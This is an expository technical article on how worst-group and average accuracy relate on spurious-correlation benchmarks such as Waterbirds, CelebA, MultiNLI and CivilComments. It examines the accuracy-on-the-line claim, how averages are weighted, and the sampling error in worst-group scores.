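# Worst-group and average accuracy on spurious-correlation benchmarks

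## The four benchmarks, group accuracy and the accuracy-on-the-line claim

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the groups that researchers define in its test data. They report it alongside average accuracy because the two can differ widely. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image-recognition network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds in Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs. The network's average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%, where random guessing would score 50%.

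Results from a single model reveal little about how worst-group and average accuracy vary together. Across many models, worst-group accuracy might rise steadily with average accuracy, stay flat or fall. Results on other datasets give some reason to expect a steady rise. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on shifted data often follows ordinary test accuracy so closely that a straight line fits the results across models. Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments can be used to check whether the same holds for worst-group accuracy.

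### Groups and how to score them

Every example in these benchmarks has an input (an image or a text), a label for the classifier to predict, and a spurious attribute. The spurious attribute is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it, such as the background in Waterbirds. The property that does define the label, here the bird itself, is the core feature. A group consists of the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. The majority groups are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A classifier that used only the background would get every majority image right and every minority image wrong.

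Write $\text{acc}_g(f)$ for the share of test examples in group $g$ that a classifier $f$ labels correctly. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g}\ \text{acc}_g(f), \qquad \text{average accuracy}(f) = \sum_g p_g\,\text{acc}_g(f),$$

where the weights $p_g$ add up to one (papers differ in which weights they use). A rare group has a small weight and hardly moves the sum. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, and Sagawa and colleagues weight their Waterbirds average by the training proportions. A network that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would therefore score 98.8% on average and zero in its worst group.

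Their ResNet-50 came from standard training, which the field calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on one example. One might guess that ERM simply neglects the 56 rare images, since they carry so little weight in the average. That isn't what happened in this run. After 300 passes through the data the network classified the whole training set correctly, rare groups included, and still missed four in ten test images in its worst group. The failure lay in generalisation, which was good on average and poor for that group. A plausible reading is that the network leaned on the background where it could and memorised the exceptions. It also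 explains why group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO: minimising the loss of the group with the highest loss), a method that the authors took over from earlier work, did not close the gap by itself, because a network that fits every training example leaves almost no loss to minimise in any group.

### How researchers built the four benchmarks

To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasted them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background and 5% on the other. The 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds,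 so the training set must hold about 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds. About 180 of those landbirds are on water, roughly three times the number of waterbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, they instead split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because the dataset is so small that a 5% share would have left too few images to measure accuracy on. Only a synthetic benchmark allows this, since nobody can generate more examples of a rare group of real faces or sentences.

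CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with tags for facial attributes. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. "Dark" covers every face that lacks the blond tag. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, the smallest of the four groups. The correlation between hair colour and gender was already in the photographs rather than introduced to create the benchmark.

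MultiNLI is a text benchmark in which each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the crowdsourced examples, contradictions contain negation words unusually often. The spurious attribute is therefore whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and combining its two values with the three labels gives six groups. The list omits "not", so the groups without negation still contain some negated sentences. The smallest group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. The official test labels can be used only through a leaderboard that gives no scores by group, so the benchmark uses a new split of the pooled public data, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. Holding out half the data makes it possible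 to measure accuracy on the rare groups with some precision.

The next table lists the sizes alongside the scores of the ERM models, which Sagawa and colleagues trained until the models fitted the training data almost perfectly. For MultiNLI, they used BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Smallest group | Its share | ERM average | ERM worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
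| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 0.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 0.7% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

CivilComments fits the scheme less neatly. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) adapted it from a large archive of reader comments on online articles for *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift. Their version has 448,000 comments across all splits, and the training and test comments come from different articles. The label is whether raters judged the comment toxic. The spurious attribute is a list of eight yes-or-no entries, one for each identity a comment may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Classifiers trained on such data tend to treat the mere mention of certain identities as a sign of toxicity.

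Each of the eight identities defines two groups, one of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments. The benchmark's score is the lowest accuracy among these sixteen groups. The groups overlap. For example, one of the published comments, a harmless question about what Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing, belongs to two groups. A comment that mentions none of the identities belongs to no group, so it affects the average accuracy but not the worst-group accuracy. On the other three benchmarks, every test example belongs to exactly one group.

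### The claim that accuracy stays on the line

Miller and colleagues compared models' accuracy on two data distributions at a time. They trained models on samples from the first distribution, then tested them on held-out data from it and on data from the second, shifted distribution. In a scatter plot, each model is one point, with its accuracy on the first distribution on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the second on the vertical axis. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to recent neural networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations of the models and their intermediate checkpoints.

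On many shifts the points fell close to a straight line. The line usually differed from the diagonal because models did worse on the shifted data, by an amount predictable from their ordinary accuracy. The table lists the main cases, with $R^2$ as the measure of fit (1 means every point lies on the line).

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
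| | CIFAR-10.2, a second re-collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| | CINIC-10, same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| | STL-10, nine of the ten classes | 456 | 0.995 |
| | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| | CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects (pose of rendered objects) | Changed rendering conditions | 39 | 0.975 |
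| FMoW-WILDS (land use in satellite images) | Images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (animals in camera-trap photographs) | New cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The result impressed people because the fits were tight and also held up under changes in training. On CIFAR-10 and several of the other datasets, longer training, different hyperparameters or a smaller training set moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

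Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ by $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where accuracy is hard to improve. It also removes the ceiling at 100%, which a straight line in raw accuracies would eventually cross. The ResNet-50 from the beginning would be at 1.93 on the horizontal axis and 0.25 on the vertical. The probit scale also improves the fit, though only modestly where the raw fit is already good. On ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, $R^2$ rises from 0.98 on raw axes to 1.0 (rounded) on probit axes.

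There is a theoretical reason for the probit as well. Take a problem with labels $y = \pm 1$ in which each input is $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weight vector $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu / (\|\theta\|\sigma))$, so its probit accuracy is the ratio of signal to noise along $\theta$. Now let the shift change the mean to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and the noise to $\gamma\sigma$. Miller and colleagues derive

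$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$, and the second is each model's deviation from that line. In $d$ dimensions the deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, because a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. This requires $\Delta$ to be independent of $\theta$; the relation can be far from linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses $\Delta$.

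That independence is doubtful when the shift involves a spurious attribute. In Waterbirds, the majority and minority groups pair birds with different backgrounds, and the background helps a classifier predict the labels in the training data. The direction of the shift is therefore related by construction to the direction the model has learned. A line might still appear for some other reason, but the Gaussian argument gives no reason to expect one.

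### How far the claim reaches

Miller and colleagues found that some shifts do not produce a clear line. In Camelyon17-WILDS, where models look for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% ordinary accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Adding plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. They therefore limited their formal conjecture to particular shifts, including CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 and the one in FMoW-WILDS. For models trained by ERM on the respective training distribution, they conjectured that a line on probit axes predicts shifted accuracy to within one percentage point.

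Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the common line for CIFAR-10 and FMoW-WILDS but formed a separate line on iWildCam-WILDS. The ResNet-50 and BERT models of Sagawa and colleagues also started from pretrained weights, so they are borderline cases for the conjecture.

Miller and colleagues did not test Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI or CivilComments, though they did use three other datasets from WILDS, the collection that includes CivilComments. Their closest test was on FMoW-WILDS, for which they also plotted accuracy on the worst of five world regions, generally Africa. Worst-region accuracy followed a line too, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Worst-group accuracy can therefore stay on the line even when the gap between groups is wide. On FMoW-WILDS, Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 55.3% on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from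 Africa.

I would be wary of carrying this over, though.

 

FMoW-WILDS defines its regions only by location, and nothing in their construction creates a trade-off between one region's accuracy and another's. In Waterbirds, each group is a combination of label and background, so relying more on the background raises accuracy in the majority groups and lowers it in the minority groups.

### Why a line would make average accuracy enough

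Worst-group accuracy is an accuracy under distribution shift. Koh and colleagues use the term subpopulation shift for test data that contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions. If each example belongs to one group, accuracy under such a shift is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. It reaches that minimum when the test set is drawn entirely from the worst group. However, the worst group can change from model to model, whereas the experiments behind the accuracy-on-the-line claim mostly hold the shifted test set fixed.

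If the points for these benchmarks lay tightly along a rising line, a model with higher average accuracy would also have higher worst-group accuracy. Developers could then choose the model with the best average and avoid the expense of labelling groups. Miller and colleagues draw this implication for model selection wherever the correlation holds. They add that a training method deserves credit for robustness only if its models land above the ERM line, since improving average accuracy would move models along the line anyway. Average accuracy would be a sufficient target for ranking models, but it would not guarantee acceptable worst-group accuracy, because a model on the line could have 97% average accuracy and 60% worst-group accuracy.

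The published scores offer weak evidence against the accuracy-on-the-line claim. Sagawa and colleagues also ran ERM with a much stronger penalty on large weights. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7% and worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, which is consistent with the two rising and falling together. On CelebA, average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8% while worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%. That 3.3-point drop could easily be noise, since it is smaller than the 3.7-point standard deviation they report for the worst-group accuracy of another ERM model on CelebA.

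On CivilComments, the conflict between average and worst-group accuracy appears across training methods. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) compared a new method, Fish, with ERM and the other WILDS baselines. ERM had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy, so choosing among these methods by average accuracy would have selected the worst one for the worst group. This comparison does not contradict the conjecture, which concerns only ERM models.

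## How average accuracy is computed on each benchmark

A model's average accuracy depends on how much weight each group gets, and papers on these benchmarks do not all use the same weights. On CelebA and MultiNLI, weighting groups by their shares of the training set gives nearly the same average as using their shares of the test set. On Waterbirds, the two averages can differ by ten points for the same model because the group proportions are very different in the training and test sets.

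### Three averages for one Waterbirds model

Half the birds in the Waterbirds test set appear on their matching background, compared with 95% in the training set. To keep this from distorting the average, Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy in each of the four groups and weight it by the group's share of the training set. This training-weighted average estimates how often the model would be right on new images with the training set's mix of birds and backgrounds. Other researchers report the raw test average, the share of all test images classified correctly, or group-balanced accuracy, the plain mean of the four group accuracies. Researchers may call any of the three "average accuracy".

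A hypothetical model shows how much they can differ. The image counts in the table come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on training networks to withstand changes in group proportions.

| Group | Model's accuracy | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.5% | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 60% | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 97% | 1,057 | 642 |

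$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{training-weighted} &= \frac{3498(99.5)+184(80)+56(60)+1057(97)}{4795} = 97.7\% \\[4pt]
\text{raw test} &= \frac{2255(99.5)+2255(80)+642(60)+642(97)}{5794} = 87.3\% \\[4pt]
\text{group-balanced} &= \frac{99.5+80+60+97}{4} = 84.1\%
\end{aligned}
$$

Most of the drop from 97.7% to 87.3% comes from landbirds on water, which make up 3.8% of the training images and 38.9% of the test images. A classifier that used only the background would show a much larger gap, because it would score 95.0% on the training-weighted average and exactly 50% on each of the other two measures.

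For the accuracy-on-the-line claim, the training-weighted average belongs on the horizontal axis, because ordinary accuracy there means accuracy on the training distribution. The Waterbirds test set has a different distribution, in which backgrounds do not predict the type of bird, so the raw test average already measures accuracy under distribution shift. Plotting worst-group accuracy against the raw test average therefore compares two accuracies under shift.

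The Waterbirds validation set has the same balance as the test set, with about half of each kind of bird on each background. Picking training settings by plain validation accuracy therefore already favours models that do well on the minority groups. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the set so that they could compare training methods under stable settings, and they warn that tuning for the worst group on a skewed validation set might be noisier. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, suspect that the balanced set makes methods that tune on it look better than they are.

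### Published averages on different scales

The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, trained the same architecture by ERM on their own rebuilt version of Waterbirds, again with a 95% correlation, and report 85.6% and 71.3%. The two averages are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the second model gave up twelve points of average accuracy to gain eleven in the worst group. Weighting alone can cause a gap of similar size, since the invented model's raw test average is ten points below its training-weighted average with the same predictions. Differences in training may also explain part of the gap, because Ghaznavi and colleagues balanced the classes and held out a fifth of the data. Le and colleagues' ERM model has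 an average of 91.5%, between the other two, but its worst-group accuracy of 74.9% is higher than both.

A simple bound helps to identify which average a paper has used. If the worst group has accuracy $W$ and weight $p$, the average is highest when the model gets everything else right, so

$$\text{average} \le 1 - p\,(1-W).$$

If the worst-group accuracy $W$ is 60%, the average cannot exceed 90% when the four groups are weighted equally. With the raw test weights it cannot exceed 95.6%, even if the worst group is the smaller waterbirds-on-land group. The published average of 97.3% with a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% is possible only with weights close to the training weights.

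*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) defines average accuracy as the equal-weight mean over groups. However, its Waterbirds table uses ERM figures from Sagawa and colleagues, with 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method, with the same architecture, has 89.6% average and 89.0% worst-group accuracy, so it seems to lower average accuracy by 7.7 points. Under the equal-weight definition, ERM could average at most 90.0% across the four Waterbirds groups, and the drop would be at most 0.4 points. The table also lists group DRO with 97.4% average and 86.0% worst-group accuracy, but these figures come from different models in the original results. The model that averaged 97.4% had a worst-group accuracy of 76.9%, and the model with 86.0% worst-group accuracy averaged 93.2%.

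Even a label such as "mean group accuracy" does not reliably show how the groups were weighted. Ghaznavi and colleagues report a mean group accuracy of 93.3% on CelebA for an ERM model with 57.2% worst-group accuracy, but an equal-weight mean over the four groups could be no higher than 89.3%. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) reports average accuracy and "unbiased" accuracy in separate columns, which avoids some of this confusion. Le and colleagues define unbiased accuracy as accuracy on a test set sampled so that the attribute and the label are uncorrelated.

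### How much of the average is the worst group itself

In the training-weighted average, waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%. If the invented model's accuracy on them rose from 60% to 90%, the average would rise by only 0.35 points. Group-balanced accuracy would rise by 7.5 points. (Worst-group accuracy would go up by 20 points rather than 30, because landbirds on water, at 80%, would become the worst group.)

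A heavy weight creates a correlation by arithmetic alone. Suppose that the same group $w$ is the worst in every model and that the group accuracies vary independently from model to model, with standard deviations $\sigma_g$. The correlation between worst-group and average accuracy is then

$$\rho = \frac{p_w\,\sigma_w}{\sqrt{\sum_g p_g^2\,\sigma_g^2}}.$$

With equal weights and equal spreads, this comes to 0.5 even though the groups' accuracies are unrelated. The worst group's accuracy usually varies more than the others', which strengthens the effect. The last row of the table assumes a standard deviation of 10 points for waterbirds on land and 2 points for each of the other groups.

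| | Training-weighted | Raw test | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 11.1% | 25% |
| Gain when their accuracy rises from 60% to 90% | 0.35 points | 3.3 points | 7.5 points |
| Built-in correlation, equal spreads | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Built-in correlation, unequal spreads | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

A plot of worst-group against group-balanced accuracy could therefore show a correlation of 0.94 even if models that do better on the other images don't tend to do better on the worst group. The formula gives a baseline rather than a forecast, because it assumes that group accuracies are independent. In practice they are not, since a model that relies more on the background gains accuracy in some groups and loses it in others. Leaving the worst group out of the average removes the overlap, and using the training weights nearly removes it.

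The bound from the previous section also limits where points can fall. If group-balanced accuracy is 97%, worst-group accuracy must be at least 88%, and the range of possible values narrows until both are 100%. A training-weighted average sets no lower limit on worst-group accuracy until it passes 98.8%.

### CelebA and MultiNLI keep their natural mix

CelebA consists of real photographs, so its average accuracy reflects the natural mix of faces in the official test split. *ExMap* (2024) gives the group counts for all the splits. Blond men make up 0.9% of both the training and test images. The shares of the other groups differ somewhat between the two sets. For example, non-blond women make up 44% of the training set and 49% of the test set. The test groups range from 180 to 9,767 images, although Mitchell and colleagues call them balanced.

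Le and colleagues report group accuracies for a ResNet-18 trained by ERM on CelebA: 78.5% for non-blond women, 98.9% for non-blond men, 98.9% for blond women and 50.2% for blond men. Weighting these by the official training counts gives 89.5%, weighting them by the official test counts gives 88.5%, and weighting them equally gives 81.6%. Le and colleagues report an average of 89.4%, which matches weighting the groups by their proportions in their own test split. On CelebA, then, a reader mainly needs to know whether an average weights the groups equally.

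MultiNLI is similar. Its splits come from one shuffled pool, so each group has almost the same share of the training and test sets.

Some papers alter the dataset. *HSFM* (2026), which introduces a method for editing a network's features, also tests on a variant of CelebA called CelebA\*. This variant has 5,000 training images in each majority group, 100 in each minority group, and 100 test images in every group. Because the test groups are the same size, the raw test average equals group-balanced accuracy, so averages on CelebA\* and CelebA are not comparable.

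### Competing group definitions on CivilComments

Researchers also disagree about how to define the groups in CivilComments. The sixteen groups in the WILDS version overlap, so their shares do not add up to one, and researchers cannot calculate average accuracy by weighting the sixteen group accuracies. They have to calculate it directly from the test comments.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) uses a simpler scheme, in which the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. This produces four groups that do not overlap:

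| Group | Test comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, no identity | 74,780 | 55.9% |
| Non-toxic, some identity | 43,778 | 32.7% |
| Toxic, no identity | 6,455 | 4.8% |
| Toxic, some identity | 8,769 | 6.6% |

Comments that mention no identity make up 61% of the test set. They count towards the average and the four-group score, but not the sixteen-group score, which covers only the other 39%. The average is also easy to inflate, since labelling every comment non-toxic would give 88.6% average accuracy and zero worst-group accuracy under either definition.

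The definition of the groups can change the worst-group score of an unchanged model. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists ERM's accuracy in each of the sixteen groups. Among toxic comments, accuracy ranges from 57.4% for those that mention Christians to 74.6% for those that mention Black people. Merging the eight toxic groups would probably give a score in the sixties, several points above the lowest group's. The merged score is not guaranteed to be higher, though, because errors on comments that belong to several groups would count only once. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* leaves the CivilComments scores of two earlier methods out of its comparison because their papers used the other definition.

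### Sampling error in the worst group

CelebA's official test set has 19,962 photographs, but worst-group accuracy usually rests on the 180 that show blond men. Treat these as a random sample of $n$ photographs, each of which the model classifies correctly with probability $p$. The number of correct answers has variance $np(1-p)$, so the measured accuracy has the standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

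For Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model, with $p = 0.411$ and $n = 180$, this gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval is 34% to 48%, assuming the labels are correct, though some of CelebA's are wrong. At 90% accuracy the standard error is still 2.2 points. Each photograph accounts for 0.56 points of accuracy. Under a stronger weight penalty, accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%, or from 74 correct photographs to 68, which looked like possible evidence against the accuracy-on-the-line claim.

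Two models tested on the same photographs share some of this error, so the standard error of their difference depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happened on 30 of the 180 photographs, a difference of six photographs (3.3 points) would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the drop could still easily be due to chance even in this paired comparison.

The other benchmarks allow more precise measurements. ERM's standard error is about 1.9 points for the 642 waterbirds on land and 1.6 points for MultiNLI's 886 entailments with negation, if those are the worst groups. In the four-group version of CivilComments, even the smallest group has 6,455 test comments and a standard error of around 0.6 points.

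Accuracy also varies between training runs. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports a mean worst-group accuracy of 67.2% over three runs of class-balanced ERM on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. All three runs used the same test photographs, so this spread comes from training.

Sampling error also limits how closely the points in the plots can fit a line. If true worst-group accuracy varied across CelebA models with a standard deviation of 5 points and followed average accuracy perfectly, independent errors of 3.7 points would still reduce $R^2$ to about 0.65. The real limit is higher because the models share their test images, so part of the error moves all the points together. Even so, an $R^2$ of 0.99, like those Miller and colleagues found on large test sets, would be unlikely with only 180 photographs.

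### Why the lowest measured score is too low

Worst-group accuracy also tends to underestimate the true accuracy of the worst group. Let $w$ be the group with the lowest true accuracy. The lowest measured accuracy cannot be higher than the measured accuracy of $w$, and it is lower whenever another group scores below $w$ by chance. Since the measured accuracy of $w$ equals its true accuracy on average, the lowest measured accuracy is, on average, at or below the true accuracy of $w$.

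The bias is negligible when one group is far behind. In the hypothetical Waterbirds model, the two weakest groups are 20 points apart and their standard errors are below 2 points, so chance will almost never reverse their order. The bias becomes noticeable when a training method has brought the groups' accuracies close together. If a CelebA model were truly 90% accurate in all four groups, its measured worst-group accuracy would average about 89%, mostly because of the uncertainty in the measured accuracy for blond men. Measured scores therefore slightly understate the progress of methods that even out accuracy across groups.

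The bias grows with the number of groups. If groups have equal true accuracy and independent errors of equal size, the lowest measured accuracy is on average 1.03 standard errors below the true accuracy with four groups and 1.77 with sixteen. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets that pairs object classes with artificial visual styles, approximates this bias as $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard errors for large $m$, where $m$ is the number of groups. The formula overstates the bias here, giving 1.67 standard errors for four groups and 2.35 for sixteen.

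Resampling the test set does not fix the problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) studied summary measures of the gaps between groups. Sampling noise inflates these measures for the same reason that it lowers a minimum. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the data, missed the true disparity far more often than they should, because they describe the uncertainty around a biased estimate.

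*Stylized Meta-Album* suggests averaging accuracy over the three worst groups instead of using only the worst. With 64 groups, choosing training settings by this average led to higher worst-group test accuracy on five of six datasets than choosing them by the worst group alone. The average helps much less on a four-group benchmark, because the three worst groups make up three quarters of group-balanced accuracy.

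## Worst-group against average accuracy across hundreds of trained models

Three studies have plotted worst-group accuracy, or something close to it, against other accuracies for large sets of models. One study's plots, which cover Waterbirds and CelebA, are the closest to the accuracy-on-the-line claim. Worst-group accuracy in these plots mostly rises with average accuracy but stays flat over part of the range. The other two use different axes, so their results need careful interpretation before they can be compared with the claim.

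### Waterbirds and CelebA under standard training

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained 78 image models on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, all by ERM. The models ranged from older convolutional networks such as AlexNet to vision transformers, and from no pretraining to pretraining on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet. The plot shows worst-group accuracy against the training-weighted average, the two quantities that the accuracy-on-the-line claim relates.

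Izmailov and colleagues also trained 40 models on FMoW-WILDS, scored by the worst world region, and 40 on the chest X-ray dataset CXR-14. The X-ray plots use the worst group's area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Another set of plots keeps the same horizontal axis but shows each model's worst-group score after last-layer retraining. The table gives the straight-line fits for both sets of plots.

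| Dataset | Models | Slope, original model | $r^2$ | Slope, after retraining | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 78 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 40 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CXR-14 | 40 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On Waterbirds, each extra point of average accuracy goes with 8.3 extra points of worst-group accuracy. Very little of this relationship arises because the average includes the worst group. If waterbirds on land are the worst group in every model, an 8.3-point rise in their accuracy adds only 0.1 points to the training-weighted average, and the other 0.9 points come from the other three groups. On CelebA, blond men contribute about 0.03 points of each one-point rise in the average. Models that do better on the rest of the data therefore tend to do better on the worst group too.

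Izmailov and colleagues describe both relations as not entirely linear, despite an $r^2$ of 0.9. On Waterbirds, many models have a worst-group accuracy of about 20% whatever their average accuracy. On CelebA, the relation is flat among the models with the highest worst-group accuracy, 40% to 50%.

A fitted line can have a high $r^2$ even when the data contain a flat stretch of this kind. Suppose models are spread evenly along the horizontal axis, and worst-group accuracy is constant over the lowest third of the range and rises linearly after that. A single line fitted to all the points would still have an $r^2$ of 0.93.

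The choice of scale also matters, because the axes show raw accuracies, whereas Miller and colleagues made their claim for probit axes, and a straight line on probit axes is curved on raw ones. For example, a probit line through two invented models, one with 90% average and 20% worst-group accuracy and the other with 98% and 85%, would have a slope on raw axes of about 4 at the lower end and about 12 at the upper end. Some upward bend in the Waterbirds plot is therefore expected if their claim holds. The flat stretch is harder to reconcile with the claim, because models with equal worst-group accuracy and different averages lie on a horizontal stretch on either scale.

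The flat stretch on CelebA is weaker evidence than the one on Waterbirds. A ResNet-101 with an average accuracy of 95.45% has the best worst-group accuracy, 51%. ConvNeXt XLarge, a more recent convolutional network, has a higher average of 96.2% but a lower worst-group accuracy. The fitted slope predicts a worst-group advantage of only 2.9 points for ConvNeXt XLarge, while the standard error of each worst-group score is 3.7 points because the test set has only 180 blond men. The difference between 40% and 50% is 18 photographs. Noise explains much less of the flat stretch on Waterbirds, where the test set has 642 waterbirds on land and the standard error is 1.6 points at 20% accuracy.

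Other papers cite this study for a linear relation between average and worst-group accuracy, but on these two benchmarks it claims that relation for the retrained models. Their $r^2$ rounds to 1.0, and the models with the highest average accuracy also have the highest worst-group accuracy after retraining. However, the two accuracies come from different classifiers. The plot shows the average accuracy of the original network on the horizontal axis and, on the vertical axis, the worst-group accuracy of a new linear layer fitted to group-balanced data on top of that network's features. This supports the view that networks with higher average accuracy have better features for recognising birds or hair colour. The worst-group accuracy of the original network, which is what a developer gets by deploying it, follows the looser, partly flat relation.

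### Accuracy on one background against accuracy on the other

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *On the nonlinear correlation of ML performance between data subpopulations*, trained 500 models on each of six datasets, again by ERM. They combined five networks pretrained on ImageNet (two MobileNets and three ResNets) with five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths, from 1 to 25 passes through the data. Three of the datasets have a spurious correlation:

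| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Share of each class with its usual attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 88% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 80% |
| Modified CIFAR, version 1 | Moves by air or by land | Vehicle or animal | 90% |

In the other three datasets, one kind of image is rarer than the other in training, but an image's kind does not help predict its label. PACS mixes photographs with cartoons, OfficeHome mixes product pictures with clip art, and the second version of the CIFAR set has nine vehicles for every animal.

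Liang and colleagues divide each dataset into a majority and a minority subpopulation and plot accuracy on one against accuracy on the other. The two subpopulations share no images, so none of the correlation comes from overlap. The models fall close to a single curve, which they call a "moon shape". On the datasets with a spurious correlation, minority accuracy first falls as majority accuracy rises, and beyond a turning point the two rise together. The curve bends much more gently on the datasets without a spurious correlation. In a controlled experiment on CIFAR images, a stronger spurious correlation in the training data bent the curve further, which supports the link between spurious correlation and the bend.

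Probit axes straighten the relation between worst-group and average accuracy on the three datasets without a spurious correlation. On the other three it stays curved, and the paper reports a clear difference in the $R^2$ of the linear fits between the two sets of datasets. The curvature is also evident without a fit, because worst-group accuracy falls over part of the range as average accuracy rises. The probit scale preserves the order of accuracies, so the relation also falls there on probit axes, and no rising line can describe it.

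The curve falls at the low end of majority accuracy, so the fall doesn't necessarily affect a choice among well-tuned models, which may all lie on the rising part. Stopping some runs too early doesn't fully explain the curve, because it also appears among models trained for the same number of epochs. On the CIFAR images, it also appears among networks trained from scratch.

Liang and colleagues illustrate why such a regular curve is surprising. Any two models on the curve can be combined by tossing a biased coin for each image to decide which model makes the prediction. Changing the coin's bias moves the combined classifier along the straight segment between the two models. Because the curve lies below that segment, the combined classifier has higher minority accuracy than trained models with the same majority accuracy. Better combinations of the two accuracies are therefore easy to reach,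 yet none of the 500 training runs produced one.

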